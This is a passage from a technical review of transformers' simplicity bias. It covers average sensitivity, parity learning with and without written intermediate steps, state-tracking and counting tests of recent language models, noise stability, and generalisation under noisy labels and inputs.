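| Setting a value once (x = 4) | 0.08 | Learned, but worse on longer lists | Perfect at all lengths |
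| Overwriting with a constant (x = 4, then x = 2) | 0.08 | Learned, but worse on longer lists | Perfect at all lengths |
| Adding to the current value (x = x + 5) | 0.76 | Failed on longer lists | Perfect at all lengths |
| Swapping two variables (x, y = y, x) | 0.75 | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Learned, with limited success on longer lists |

On the first two tasks, transformers without position vectors got worse as soon as the lists exceeded 256 updates. Those with rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode position, maintained their performance up to roughly ten times that length. Both tasks have low sensitivity, so something else must explain these failures, perhaps that attention spreads out over long inputs.

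The failure on swaps fits the low-sensitivity bias better, and among the lists with swaps, the more sensitive ones were harder. But adding and swapping are about equally sensitive, and Gated DeltaNet mastered only adding, so sensitivity is only part of what makes these tasks hard. The paper attributes the difference between adding and swapping to order, which affects the result of swaps but not of additions.

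### Computing a parity one bit at a time

A scratchpad, or chain of thought, is a series of intermediate results that a model writes before its answer and can read as it continues. For PARITY, the model can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Let 0 stand for an even number of ones and 1 for an odd number. Each new result is 1 if the new bit and the previous result differ, and 0 if they are the same. For the string 1011:

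| Step | New bit | Previous result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last result is 1, which is correct because 1011 has three ones. At step 4 the model's input contains all four bits and the three results it has already written, but the correct output depends only on the fourth bit and the third result. If we flip the first bit and leave the written results unchanged, the correct output stays the same. The step therefore has a sensitivity of 2, and that would still be true in a string of a thousand bits.

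Hahn and Rofin's Theorem 7 extends this to every finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. The next state depends only on the current state and the new symbol, which together take a fixed number of bits to write down, however long the input is.

Each step is thus a sparse function, the kind transformers learn well. But the position of the relevant input bit changes from step to step, so the model must also locate that bit each time.

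Hahn and Rofin trained an encoder-decoder transformer to write these running parities. Its sharpness rose little with length and stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. Without these intermediate steps, sharpness was already close to 1 at about 30 bits. Their theory allows such low-sharpness solutions but does not prove that training finds one.

### Learning guarantees for written steps

Wen and colleagues prove that training on intermediate steps can reduce the number of examples a simplified one-layer transformer needs to learn the parity of k secret bits among n. Without the steps, a training process that has limited memory and passes over the data a fixed number of times needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with k. If the training data include the running parities as steps, the number grows almost linearly with n. The network can represent the function even without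 the steps, so Wen and colleagues conclude that its expressive power is not the bottleneck.

Steps help because they create correlations that gradient descent can follow, whereas no single input bit correlates with the label when the model predicts it directly. If the last written result is 0, the next result equals the next secret bit, and if it is 1, the next result is the opposite of that bit. The token at the predicting position is the last result, so the network can learn a separate rule for each case. Under either rule, the next secret bit is the only input bit that correlates with the target, and attention concentrates on it. In the 30-bit experiments, the amount of data needed grew linearly with k when the model was trained with steps, instead of exponentially.

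The theorem requires k to lie between about n/(log n)⁵ and n/(log n)⁴, so a string of a million bits can have at most a few dozen secret bits. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) covers larger values of k by combining bits in pairs. With eight secret bits, the model computes four products of two bits each, then two products of those results, then the final product. A single attention layer can compute each product by averaging the two bits, written as −1 or +1, and applying a fixed function to the average. The average is 0 if the bits differ and −1 or +1 if they agree, so it determines the product.

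A transformer can provably learn the parity of k secret bits in an n-bit string with a single gradient update, given long enough strings, slightly more than n² examples, and teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier results at every step. Without teacher forcing, log₂ k updates are enough, or five for 32 secret bits, provided that the model blocks any output that relies on steps it hasn't yet learned.

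Controlling these errors also mattered in experiments. Kim and Suzuki trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 64-bit strings, with 32 relevant bits in each. A model trained only on final answers made no progress. Another model received labels for the intermediate results but had to build on its own earlier outputs. Its intermediate results improved, but its final answers did not. Models trained with teacher forcing, or with a check that blocked unreliable steps, solved the task.

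### Separating the steps from the extra labels

In both theoretical results, the training data contain correct intermediate answers. In the format that Wen and colleagues use, the first step is the first secret bit and each later step adds one more, so the labels help reveal which bits matter. The benefit could therefore come from this extra information rather than from the lower sensitivity of each step.

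Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments help separate the two. They trained transformers in three formats: with only the final answer, with a running parity as the label at each input bit, and with the running parities written out after the string. The second and third formats supply the same labels, but the model can read its earlier results only in the third. In the second, it has to compute the parity of all the bits so far in a single pass, so each output remains highly sensitive. The table shows the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned PARITY.

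| Network and format | 5 bits | 10 bits | 30 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 19 | 364 | Not learned |
| Transformer, label at each bit | 16 | 121 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, results written after the string | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| LSTM, final answer only | 14 | 101 | 309 |
| LSTM, label at each bit | 4 | 6 | 2 |

At 30 bits, extra labels alone were enough for the transformer to learn PARITY, and letting it read its results reduced the data it needed by a further factor of 60. The gap was larger for sums modulo 5 on strings of mixed lengths up to 20, where a transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it could read its results and two million if it couldn't. This supports the view that steps help by making each computation depend on less of the input.

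The LSTM needed far less data when the labels matched the way it updates its stored state. It did worse when it had to output the results after the string, needing 307 examples for ten-bit strings, probably because it then had to recover the whole string from that state.

Transformers also reused little of what they learned between lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this by dividing the total data needed to train a separate model for each length by the data needed to train one model on all lengths. A ratio above 1 means learning one length helps with the others. For sums modulo 5 on strings of up to ten numbers, recurrent networks scored well above 1 in the first two formats. Transformers with written steps scored 0.28, so a single model needed about 3.6 times as much data as nine separate ones combined. In every format, networks with a low ratio also failed on strings longer than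 those in training.

Sensitivity does not easily explain the low ratio, because each written step has low sensitivity at every length. The model may instead learn a separate way of finding its place for each length. In that case, writing out the steps removes high sensitivity as an obstacle to length generalisation but leaves this second obstacle.

### Tests of current language models

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, asked language models whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a string of 5 to 100 digits. Without writing out steps, Qwen3-8B was right 49.6 per cent of the time and Qwen3-32B 46.8 per cent, no better than guessing. With written steps, they reached 76.5 and 80.9 per cent. These are open models of moderate size, so the results don't show what the strongest current models can do.

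The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on this and other tasks. It reached 98.3 per cent with much shorter reasoning than the Qwen3 models, even though the training rewarded only the format and the final answer. Correct labels for the steps are therefore not always necessary, at least for a model already trained on large amounts of text.

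Xu and colleagues also tried to read the final answer from this model's internal states as it worked. The accuracy of their predictions stayed near 50 per cent until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90 per cent. So the model did not work out the answer in advance and then write steps to justify it.

Stronger models still fail on longer sensitive tasks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to write out the final values of variables after a series of updates. All four did well when updates only set or overwrote values, but when updates added to or swapped values, accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

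Counting identical items is hard at much shorter lengths. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of repeated symbols and measured the longest string each model could usually count exactly. The median was 50 symbols and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Accuracy typically fell from above 80 per cent to below 20 per cent within a narrow range of lengths.

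In 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on left the median counting limit unchanged, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a model can write down a running count, but if all the items are the same, it can't find the one it had reached. On tasks with distinguishable steps, such as following a chain of pointers, three models they tested handled loads up to several times their counting limits. A scratchpad therefore requires both low sensitivity at each step and a way for the model to find the next item.

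Counting results are only weak evidence about PARITY. A correct count gives the correct parity, but a wrong count can too. For example, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, which leaves the parity unchanged. How high a model can count also varies with the symbols, and sensitivity can't explain this because the function is the same. One frontier model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did.

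### Whether steps confirm the limit or remove it

Transformers learn PARITY more easily with written steps, but this benefit alone can't show whether the original obstacle was the sharpness of the solution or the lack of a useful gradient. Defenders of the architectural explanation argue that the benefit confirms it, because the theory predicts difficulty when a single pass must respond to many bits, and steps remove both the high sensitivity and the difficulty. The low sharpness at 300 bits and the comparison between labels that a transformer can and can't read both support this argument. But Wen and colleagues' account, in which steps create correlations for gradient descent to follow, also predicts the benefit.

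*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that sensitivity is the main obstacle. The model sees the connections of a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead away from a central node, in shuffled order and must write out the arm that ends at a given target. Only the first choice is difficult, because each later node follows from the one before it. Other researchers have shown how to express PARITY as a version of this task, so in general the task is at least as hard as PARITY. Frydenlund had earlier suggested that the task is difficult because the right choice is sensitive to a single token, the target, but found little experimental support for this.

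The difficulty came largely from the training method. In standard training the model is given the correct earlier nodes, so it can predict almost every node by looking up a single connection and never learns to trace a path back from the target. Hiding some of those nodes during training forces it to follow several connections at once, which is part of the search it needs to make the first choice. Small transformers could then learn the task, although they had more trouble as the graphs grew. Hiding nodes doesn't change the function that determines the first choice, so the function's sensitivity can't have been what kept them from learning it before. These graphs had at most five arms, however, so the result doesn't contradict theorems about very long inputs.

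Critics of the practical importance of the bias argue that a limit matters little if models can avoid it by writing out their work. For a parity of 100 digits, the model with 98.3 per cent accuracy largely bears them out. For longer inputs, a low error rate at each step is not enough. If each step is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the final parity after n steps is right with probability

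1/2 · (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ).

If each step in computing a parity has an independent one in a thousand chance of error, the final answer is correct 91 per cent of the time after 100 steps, 57 per cent after 1,000 and 50 per cent after 10,000. An error in a parity lasts until a second error cancels it, whereas in a task that keeps overwriting values, the next overwrite erases it. The sensitivity of the whole task can therefore matter even when every step has low sensitivity. This could explain why the frontier models failed on additions and swaps but not on overwriting, although the StateBench experiments do not test this explanation directly.

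Ordinary programs also contain highly sensitive computations. The StateBench paper measured the sensitivity of Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and found peaks at both very low and very high values. A model that can run code could execute such a program instead of computing the result itself, but this doesn't help when it has to track changes described in a long document.

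But failures on these tasks are weak evidence about transformers in particular. StateBench also tested pretrained models that were not trained on the tasks, including Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, and a hybrid version of it that combines attention with recurrent layers. All of these models, including those with recurrent layers, performed at chance on swaps at every length. Yet small recurrent and hybrid models trained directly on swaps had learned them at the training lengths. The pretrained models' failure on swaps therefore reflects what they learned in pretraining more than a limit of attention.

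## Whether average sensitivity is the right measure of simplicity

Average sensitivity is a good measure of simplicity for yes-or-no functions of bits. For images and text, researchers have to choose how to change an input, and two reasonable choices can give opposite results for the same function. The main alternative, noise stability, puts tighter limits on how much a function depends on large groups of inputs, but no experiment has shown that it better predicts which functions transformers learn.

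### What average sensitivity offers

Average sensitivity is easy to estimate by drawing random strings, flipping a random bit in each and counting how often the function's output changes. With 10,000 strings, the estimate of the normalised sensitivity has a standard error of at most 0.005, however long the strings are. By contrast, no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every function. This is one reason Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, chose sensitivity to measure the complexity of language tasks.

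Average sensitivity also limits how much weight a function can put on large products of bits. It equals the sum, over all products, of the squared coefficient times the number of bits. If products of at least T bits carry a share τ of the total weight, they contribute at least Tτ to this sum, so

τ ≤ as(f)/T.

A function with an average sensitivity of 3 therefore has at most a fifth of its weight on products of 15 or more bits.

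Bhattamishra and colleagues add that sensitivity is polynomially related to other measures of complexity, including degree and decision tree depth. But those relations hold for a function's maximum sensitivity over all inputs, not for its average sensitivity. The AND of 20 bits, which returns yes only for the string of all ones, has degree 20 and a sensitivity of 20 at that string. Its average sensitivity is only 0.00004, because flipping one bit of almost any other string leaves the answer at no. A low average therefore limits the weight on high-degree products but not the degree.

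### Choosing a disturbance for images and text

Vasudeva and colleagues disturb an input by adding Gaussian noise to one token at a time. Another way is to replace the token with a random one, but a random word may be nothing like the original, whereas a flipped bit is the smallest possible change. With noise, the variance sets how far the new vector lies from the old one. The researchers set it to 1 for CIFAR-10, 5 for Fashion-MNIST, and 15 for ImageNet and text.

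The variance of the noise can affect how two models compare. For example, suppose noise in one token shifts a model's score by a Gaussian amount, and the class changes if the score crosses zero. Model A's score is always 1 away from zero. Model B's score is 0.25 away on a tenth of inputs and 10 away on the rest.

| Standard deviation of the shift | Model A changes class | Model B changes class |
|---|---|---|
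| 0.2 | Almost never | 1.1% of the time |
| 2 | 31% of the time | 4.5% of the time |

Model A is less sensitive to weak noise and more sensitive to strong noise, so neither model is less sensitive in general.

The ranking did not reverse in the published comparisons. On CIFAR-10, vision transformers were less sensitive than the other networks at every noise variance that Vasudeva and colleagues tried, and the gap grew with the variance. When they replaced whole patches in images of handwritten digits, a vision transformer was again less sensitive than a fully connected network with the same training accuracy. These tests are therefore better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the gap.

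### How sensitive language tasks are

Hahn and colleagues test whether a change of wording would change the correct answer, which adding noise to a token's vector does not show. They replace words with others that fit the context. For sentiment, they measure sensitivity as the variance of the predicted sentiment, which is scored from −1 to +1. In the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", all the likely replacements for "seductive" are positive, so the sensitivity to that word is 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" include both "honest" and "bleak", and the sensitivity is 0.58.

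Changing the meaning sometimes requires changing several words together. Hahn and colleagues therefore divide a text into non-overlapping groups of words and add up the variance for each group, choosing the division that gives the largest total. This total, the block sensitivity, is roughly the number of separate places where a rewrite could change the answer.

They estimated it for 15 tasks, using the language model XLNet to suggest replacements and, for most tasks, a pretrained RoBERTa model to label the results. Sentiment and other simple classification tasks mostly had values below 3. RTE (deciding whether one text implies another), MRPC (recognising paraphrases) and WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) had the highest averages.

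Sensitivity estimates might be high only because RoBERTa labels unusual sentences erratically, so the researchers asked people to label the rewritten texts. Estimates from human labels correlated strongly with those from RoBERTa, at 0.85 for sentiment and 0.91 for RTE. The human labels gave somewhat lower estimates for RTE, but it remained clearly more sensitive than sentiment.

Simple models tended to do worse on tasks with higher block sensitivity. Across tasks, the correlation between block sensitivity and improvement over always guessing the most common label was −0.71 for a classifier that averages word vectors and −0.82 for an LSTM without pretraining, but only −0.05 for the pretrained RoBERTa. Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretraining produces internal vectors from which a low-sensitivity function can compute the answer. A task can then be highly sensitive as a function of words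 but much less so as a function of those vectors. RoBERTa was still less accurate on the more sensitive film reviews.

The sensitivity of a task can also differ greatly from that of a model trained on it. Hahn and colleagues rate MRPC among the most sensitive tasks and QQP, which asks whether two questions are equivalent, as about as sensitive as sentiment classification. But the RoBERTa models that Vasudeva and colleagues trained from scratch are more sensitive on QQP than on MRPC. The two studies disturb the text differently, but a model may also have low sensitivity because it has not learned the task. The LSTM did no better than chance on RTE, and its estimated sensitivity there was about 0.5 for every input.

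### Low sensitivity or few tokens

A function of only a few bits cannot have high average sensitivity, so a preference for low sensitivity is easy to confuse with a preference for using few inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues built artificial sequences to separate the two. Each sequence has one of two labels and contains two clues to it. The first clue is a token that appears only with that label. Each label also has its own set of "frequent" tokens, and the second clue is that the sequence contains more tokens from its label's set than from the other set. Either clue alone is enough to predict every label.

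| Copies of the decisive token | Frequent tokens, correct to incorrect | Sensitivity if the model uses the decisive token | Sensitivity if it uses the majority | Clue the model used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.2878 | Decisive token |
| 1 | 12 to 5 | 0.0339 | 0 | Majority |

When a sequence has three copies of the decisive token, replacing any single token can't remove that clue, but it can overturn a majority of 3 to 2. With one copy and a majority of 12 to 5, a single replacement can remove the decisive token but can't overturn the majority. The researchers trained a single-layer attention model on each kind of sequence, then tested it on sequences containing the wrong label's decisive token. Accuracy fell to zero when the training sequences had three copies and stayed high when they had one. In all six settings, the model used the less sensitive clue, even when this meant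 relying on many kinds of token.

This is good evidence against a general preference for few kinds of token, but weaker evidence that low sensitivity is the cause. The model starts with small weights, so its attention is nearly uniform and it behaves roughly like a linear model of token counts. Early in training, gradient descent gives each token a weight proportional to its correlation with the label. Let c be the number of copies of the decisive token, d the lead of the majority and m the number of different frequent tokens for each label. The early contributions of the decisive token and the majority to the score are in the ratio c² to d²/m, which is 9 to 1/16 with three copies and 1 to 2.45 with one copy.

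In five of the six settings, the early gradient therefore favours the clue that the model used, without reference to sensitivity. In the sixth, with one decisive token, a majority of 19 to 13 and 36 frequent tokens per label, the estimated ratio is 1 to 1, and the model still used the less sensitive clue. That result gives low sensitivity some support, but the estimate is rough. A setting with one decisive token, a majority of 10 to 7 and 20 frequent tokens per label would separate the explanations more clearly, because the majority would still survive any single replacement but the early gradient would favour the decisive token by 1 to 0.45.

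### Noise stability

Average sensitivity measures the effect of changing one input at a time, while noise stability measures the effect of disturbing all of them at once. For a string x, let y be a noisy copy that keeps each bit with probability ρ and otherwise redraws it at random. The noise stability of f is the average of f(x)f(y). With answers of −1 and +1, it is 1 if the noise never changes the answer and 0 if the two answers are unrelated. In the notation of *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, it is a sum over products of bits, which one can group by size:

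Stab_ρ(f) = Σₖ ρᵏWₖ

where Wₖ is the sum of the squared coefficients of all products of k bits. The factor ρᵏ is the probability that the noise redraws none of the k bits; if it redraws even one, the product is equally likely to keep or change its sign. With ρ = 0.9, FIRST has a stability of 0.9 and the parity of 20 bits has 0.12.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* extends the measure to real-valued inputs by replacing an input X with ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where X and Z are independent Gaussian vectors. The same formula then holds with products of bits replaced by Hermite polynomials, a standard set of polynomials for Gaussian inputs.

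High stability limits the weight on high degrees. Scale f so that its weights add up to 1, and let τ be the share on degrees of at least T. The lower degrees contribute at most 1 − τ to the stability and the higher ones at most ρᵀτ, so

Stab_ρ(f) ≤ 1 − (1 − ρᵀ)τ.

If the stability is at least 1 − δ, it follows that τ ≤ δ/(1 − ρᵀ). To guarantee that τ is at most ε, where ε is greater than δ, it is enough that

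T ≥ log(1 − δ/ε) / log ρ.

Both logarithms are negative, so the bound is positive. The paper's main text omits a minus sign, which would make the bound negative, but the proof in the appendix has the correct form. For example, with ρ = 0.9 and a stability of 0.99, at most 5 per cent of the weight can lie on degrees of 3 or more.

For functions on bit strings, this bound tends to as(f)/T as ρ approaches 1, because very little noise almost never redraws more than one bit. Noise stability at the best choice of ρ therefore gives a bound at least as good as the one from average sensitivity. The paper compares the two bounds on the weight at degrees of about 15 and above, for inputs of 256 tokens.

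| Model | Bound from average sensitivity | Bound from noise stability |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |
| Gemma | 0.043 | 0.0157 |
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The improvement ranges from a factor of 2 for BERT to almost 10 for RoBERTa. All of these figures are upper limits, so they show that noise stability is the better tool for proving that a function is simple, but not that training favours stable functions over insensitive ones. The paper also objects that average sensitivity does not explain why a few tokens have most of the influence on a language model's output, but this objection applies more to a loose theorem about average sensitivity than to the measure itself.

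### Sensitivity and stability during training

In grokking, test accuracy rises suddenly long after training accuracy has reached its maximum. Vasudeva and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113. Training accuracy levelled off by epoch 500, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 9,800. Sensitivity to small noise in the vectors representing the numbers fell steadily from about epoch 3,000, so it showed progress thousands of epochs before test accuracy did. The overall size of the weights stayed flat during the same period.

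Average sensitivity depends heavily on how the input is disturbed. Replacing either number with a different one always changes the correct sum modulo 113, so the target function has the highest possible sensitivity to replacement. But a network that has learned addition can still ignore small noise in the vectors that represent the numbers. The same network can therefore be very simple when sensitivity is measured with noise and as complex as possible when it is measured with replacement.

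A model's function also does not always become simpler as training progresses. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, a transformer learning noisy sparse parities started with high stability, which began to fall towards the target's low value well before the validation loss dropped. A researcher therefore needs to know something about the target to tell whether a rise or a fall in stability counts as progress. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) proposes the simpler method of following the trend in the test loss.

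The noise-stability researchers also rewarded stability during training. At each step, their regulariser replaces some tokens at random, runs the model again on the altered input and lowers the loss when the two sets of output probabilities agree. They compared models trained with and without this reward, using the same random seed and otherwise identical settings.

| Task | Model | Iterations without the reward | Iterations with it |
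|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 2 layers, width 128 | About 4,500 | About 3,300 |
| Next-token prediction on WikiText-2 | 4 layers, width 30 | About 4,000 | About 1,000 |

The paper reports these gains as 36 and 75 per cent, but the first figure is an increase in training speed and the second is a reduction in iterations. A 36 per cent increase in speed means 27 per cent fewer iterations, while 75 per cent fewer iterations makes training four times as fast. On noisy sparse parities with two or three relevant bits, the reported speed-up was about 35 per cent.

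The language experiment used sequences of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 500 and only 1,000 training examples, so it is weak evidence about large language models. The researchers tried many settings of the regulariser, which gave the regularised models more chances to do well. They did not compare the regulariser with a penalty on average sensitivity, so the gain may come from training with noise in general. The sparse parity results are particularly puzzling, because the regulariser rewards stability, but the network has to become less stable to learn the target.

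### Functions on which the measures disagree

The table compares five functions on strings of 101 bits. The last column is for a typical function drawn at random.

| Measure | FIRST | MAJORITY | AND | PARITY | Random function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 8 | Almost 0 | 101 | About 50 |
| Sensitivity profile | 1 at every string | 51 at 16% of strings, 0 elsewhere | 0 at nearly every string | 101 at every string | Near 50 at most strings |
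| Noise stability (ρ = 0.9) | 0.9 | About 0.71 | Almost 1 | 0.00002 | About 0.006 |
| Degree | 1 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Description length | Short | Short | Short | Short | Extremely long |

Average sensitivity and noise stability can give different orderings of simplicity, and MAJORITY is a clear example. The parity of five bits has an average sensitivity of 5 and a stability of 0.59 at ρ = 0.9. It is simpler than MAJORITY on 101 bits when measured by average sensitivity, but less simple when measured by noise stability. On longer strings, MAJORITY's average sensitivity keeps growing while its stability hardly changes. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) describes a theorem which implies that MAJORITY is essentially the most stable of the balanced functions in which no single bit has much influence.

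The sensitivity profile can distinguish functions with the same average sensitivity, which is why Kövér and colleagues need it for their theorem about random parameters. Degree is a coarser measure, since it is the same for AND, MAJORITY and PARITY. It also depends on the arithmetic used. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, points out that PARITY has degree 1 if one writes bits as 0 and 1 and adds them modulo 2.

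PARITY has a much shorter description than a typical random function, and this difference affects how well recurrent networks learn them. Hahn and colleagues trained LSTMs on random functions of up to 15 bits with chosen levels of sensitivity. After 100,000 steps, the LSTMs did little better than chance on the most sensitive functions, although LSTMs can learn PARITY, which is at least as sensitive. But estimates of description length are less settled than the other measures. *Beyond Typical Strings* (2026) finds that common estimators differ in how much their result changes when one bit of a 200-bit string is flipped, particularly for simple strings.

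The choice of measure also affects how one interprets what transformers learn. In one experiment by Abbe and colleagues, transformers learned approximately x₁ + x₂ − 1 instead of x₁x₂, which has the same values on all the training strings. Flipping either bit always changes the output of each function by 2, so both have a sensitivity of exactly 2 at every string, and neither is simpler by average sensitivity or by sensitivity profile. The learned function does have a lower degree and a higher noise stability (0.93, compared with 0.81 for x₁x₂, at ρ = 0.9 and after scaling both to the same total weight). But if one rounds the outputs to yes or no, the learned function returns yes only when both bits are +1. Its average sensitivity is then 1, while that of x₁x₂ is still 2, so the learned function is simpler by average sensitivity as well.

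## Whether the bias helps or harms generalisation

In experiments, small transformers learned the right function from data with many wrong labels and classified corrupted images better than convolutional networks did. But their preference for low-sensitivity functions can also lead them to the wrong function, especially when the errors are in the training inputs or when the data contain a simple cue that usually gives the right answer. There is less evidence on language models, and most of it is indirect.

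### Wrong labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on sparse functions with some training labels randomly flipped, then tested them on new strings with correct labels. They tuned the settings of both architectures extensively.

| Target function | String length | Wrong labels | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 bits | 40 | 5–20% | Perfect | About 50% |
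| Majority of 5 bits | 50–200 | 10–30% | Nearly perfect | Good on shorter strings, below 75% on longer ones |
| Value of 1 bit | 100–700 | 10–30% | Nearly perfect | Good on shorter strings, below 75% on longer ones |
| Random function of 5 bits | 50 | 10% | Perfect on all ten functions | Struggled to reach 75% |

The training set for the four-bit parity contained 30,000 strings, of which about 3,000 had the wrong label when the label noise was 10 per cent. At that noise level, the transformers' training accuracy levelled off near 90 per cent, so they were giving the correct answer on the mislabelled strings instead of memorising the wrong labels, although some began to memorise them after much longer training. The LSTMs fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones.

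LSTMs fail on this parity even when all the labels are correct, so the random functions are a better test of how they handle noise. With correct labels, LSTMs learned some random five-bit functions on strings of up to about 150 bits, but their accuracy fell sharply with 10 per cent noise. Stronger regularisation did not solve the LSTMs' problem on sparse parities. It first slowed the overfitting and then prevented them from fitting the training data at all.

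The transformers' advantage has limits too. With correct labels, they could learn the four-bit parity from 2,500 strings, but with 1,000 they memorised the training set in every run. They did not generalise well when only five of 100 bits were relevant. Bhattamishra and colleagues also inserted filler tokens at random places, so the function still depended on only five bits but their positions varied. Transformers then did about as well as LSTMs, and both failed on longer sequences. The researchers list this as evidence against their hypothesis.

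They also say that the bias towards low sensitivity does not directly explain the success on sparse functions. Their caution is justified because, as with random labels, a function that returns yes only on the training strings labelled yes would fit every label, including the wrong ones, and be far less sensitive than the four-bit parity. If transformers simply minimised average sensitivity, they would memorise the wrong labels. Something narrower must prevent this, such as a difficulty in singling out individual strings.

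The theoretical link between low sensitivity and good generalisation is loose. If a function's sensitivity is at most k at every string, its values on all strings within 2k bit flips of any one string determine the whole function. Gopalan and colleagues proved this theorem, and Bhattamishra and colleagues use it to bound the number of examples a learner needs. For 40 bits and k = 4, about 100 million strings lie within eight flips. This is far fewer than the trillion possible strings, but far more than the 2,500 examples that were enough in practice.

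The evidence for text is correlational. Among models that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, those with higher sensitivity had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. A pretrained RoBERTa had lower sensitivity and higher test accuracy than transformers and LSTMs trained from scratch. The correlation appeared when the researchers measured sensitivity by replacing words, but not when they measured it by adding noise to the word vectors.

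Which architecture generalises better also depends on the target. In another experiment, the label of a 30-bit string was the parity of all its bits if the first bit was 1, and the parity of four bits if it was 0. With 15,000 training examples, the transformers' bias helped them learn the four-bit rule almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance on full parity, even on the training data. LSTMs learned full parity but memorised the four-bit examples.

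### Corrupted inputs at test time

Low sensitivity has a more direct benefit when a model learns from clean inputs and then meets corrupted ones. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, give a simple bound for bit strings. If each bit flips independently with probability p, a function f changes its answer with probability at most p · as(f), where as(f) is its average sensitivity. A network that is wrong on a share ε of clean strings is therefore wrong on at most

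ε + p · as(f)

of the noisy ones. With an average sensitivity of 3, flipping 1 per cent of the bits adds at most 3 percentage points of error.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove a similar bound from the maximum sensitivity, but it can be much looser. For example, when 5 per cent of bits flip, the parity of three bits changes 13.6 per cent of the time. Average sensitivity gives a bound of 15 per cent, and maximum sensitivity gives 31 per cent.

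CIFAR-10-C tests robustness by applying 14 kinds of blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortion to the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Two vision transformers had lower sensitivity than two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and were more accurate on almost all the corruptions. This is a correlation across four networks that differ in many ways. The sensitivity measure also tests something close to robustness to added noise, so the transformers' advantage on several weather and digital effects, which look quite different from random noise, is more informative.

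To test whether sensitivity itself matters, Vasudeva and colleagues trained the same vision transformer architecture in two further ways. One added noisy copies of the images to the training set, with the original labels. The other added noise to one random patch of each image and penalised the squared difference between the network's outputs for the original and noisy versions. Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on images with various corruptions.

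The intervention is stronger evidence than the comparison between architectures, but it changes more than sensitivity. A network trained on noisy images may also learn to handle noise in particular, and the gains were largest for noise and blur. The experiment shows that training for low sensitivity can make a transformer more robust, but it does not measure how much of the original gap between transformers and convolutional networks comes from sensitivity.

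The penalty also made the solution flatter. Vasudeva and colleagues added random noise to the trained parameters and measured the effect in two ways.

| Effect of noise in the parameters | Ordinary training | Training with the sensitivity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the output | 39.2 | 9.0 |
| Share of predictions that change | 53% | 40% |

The change in output fell by a factor of more than four, but the share of changed predictions fell by only a quarter. Part of the larger drop may come from smaller outputs, since a network can also reduce the squared-difference penalty by shrinking them. The result fits the theory that links low sensitivity to flat solutions. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that it also indicates better generalisation, but acknowledge that flatness and generalisation do not always go together.

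### Flipped bits in the training inputs

Peters and colleagues study a different problem, errors in the training inputs. They compute each label from a clean bit string and then flip each bit with probability p. They train the network only on the noisy strings, paired with the original labels, and test whether it has learned the function that labels clean strings.

Suppose the true function is the AND of two bits, and each bit flips with probability 0.3. If the noisy string is 11, the original was also 11 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the correct label is slightly more likely to be 0 than 1. For the other noisy strings, 0 is even more likely. The best prediction from noisy inputs is therefore always 0. This constant function has sensitivity 0, while AND has average sensitivity 1. The constant is wrong 25 per cent of the time on both noisy and clean strings. AND is wrong 25.5 per cent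 of the time on noisy strings but always right on clean ones.

Unlike input noise, label noise leaves the true function as the best predictor. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, the correct label is still the more likely one for every string. A learner that copes well with wrong labels can therefore still learn the wrong function from noisy inputs.

In general, the best prediction for a noisy string is a weighted vote among all the strings that could have produced it, in which more similar strings carry more weight. Neighbouring noisy strings hold nearly the same vote, so they tend to get the same answer. For a random function on long strings, Peters and colleagues show that the best predictor f* has an average sensitivity of about

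as(f*) ≈ (n/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) ).

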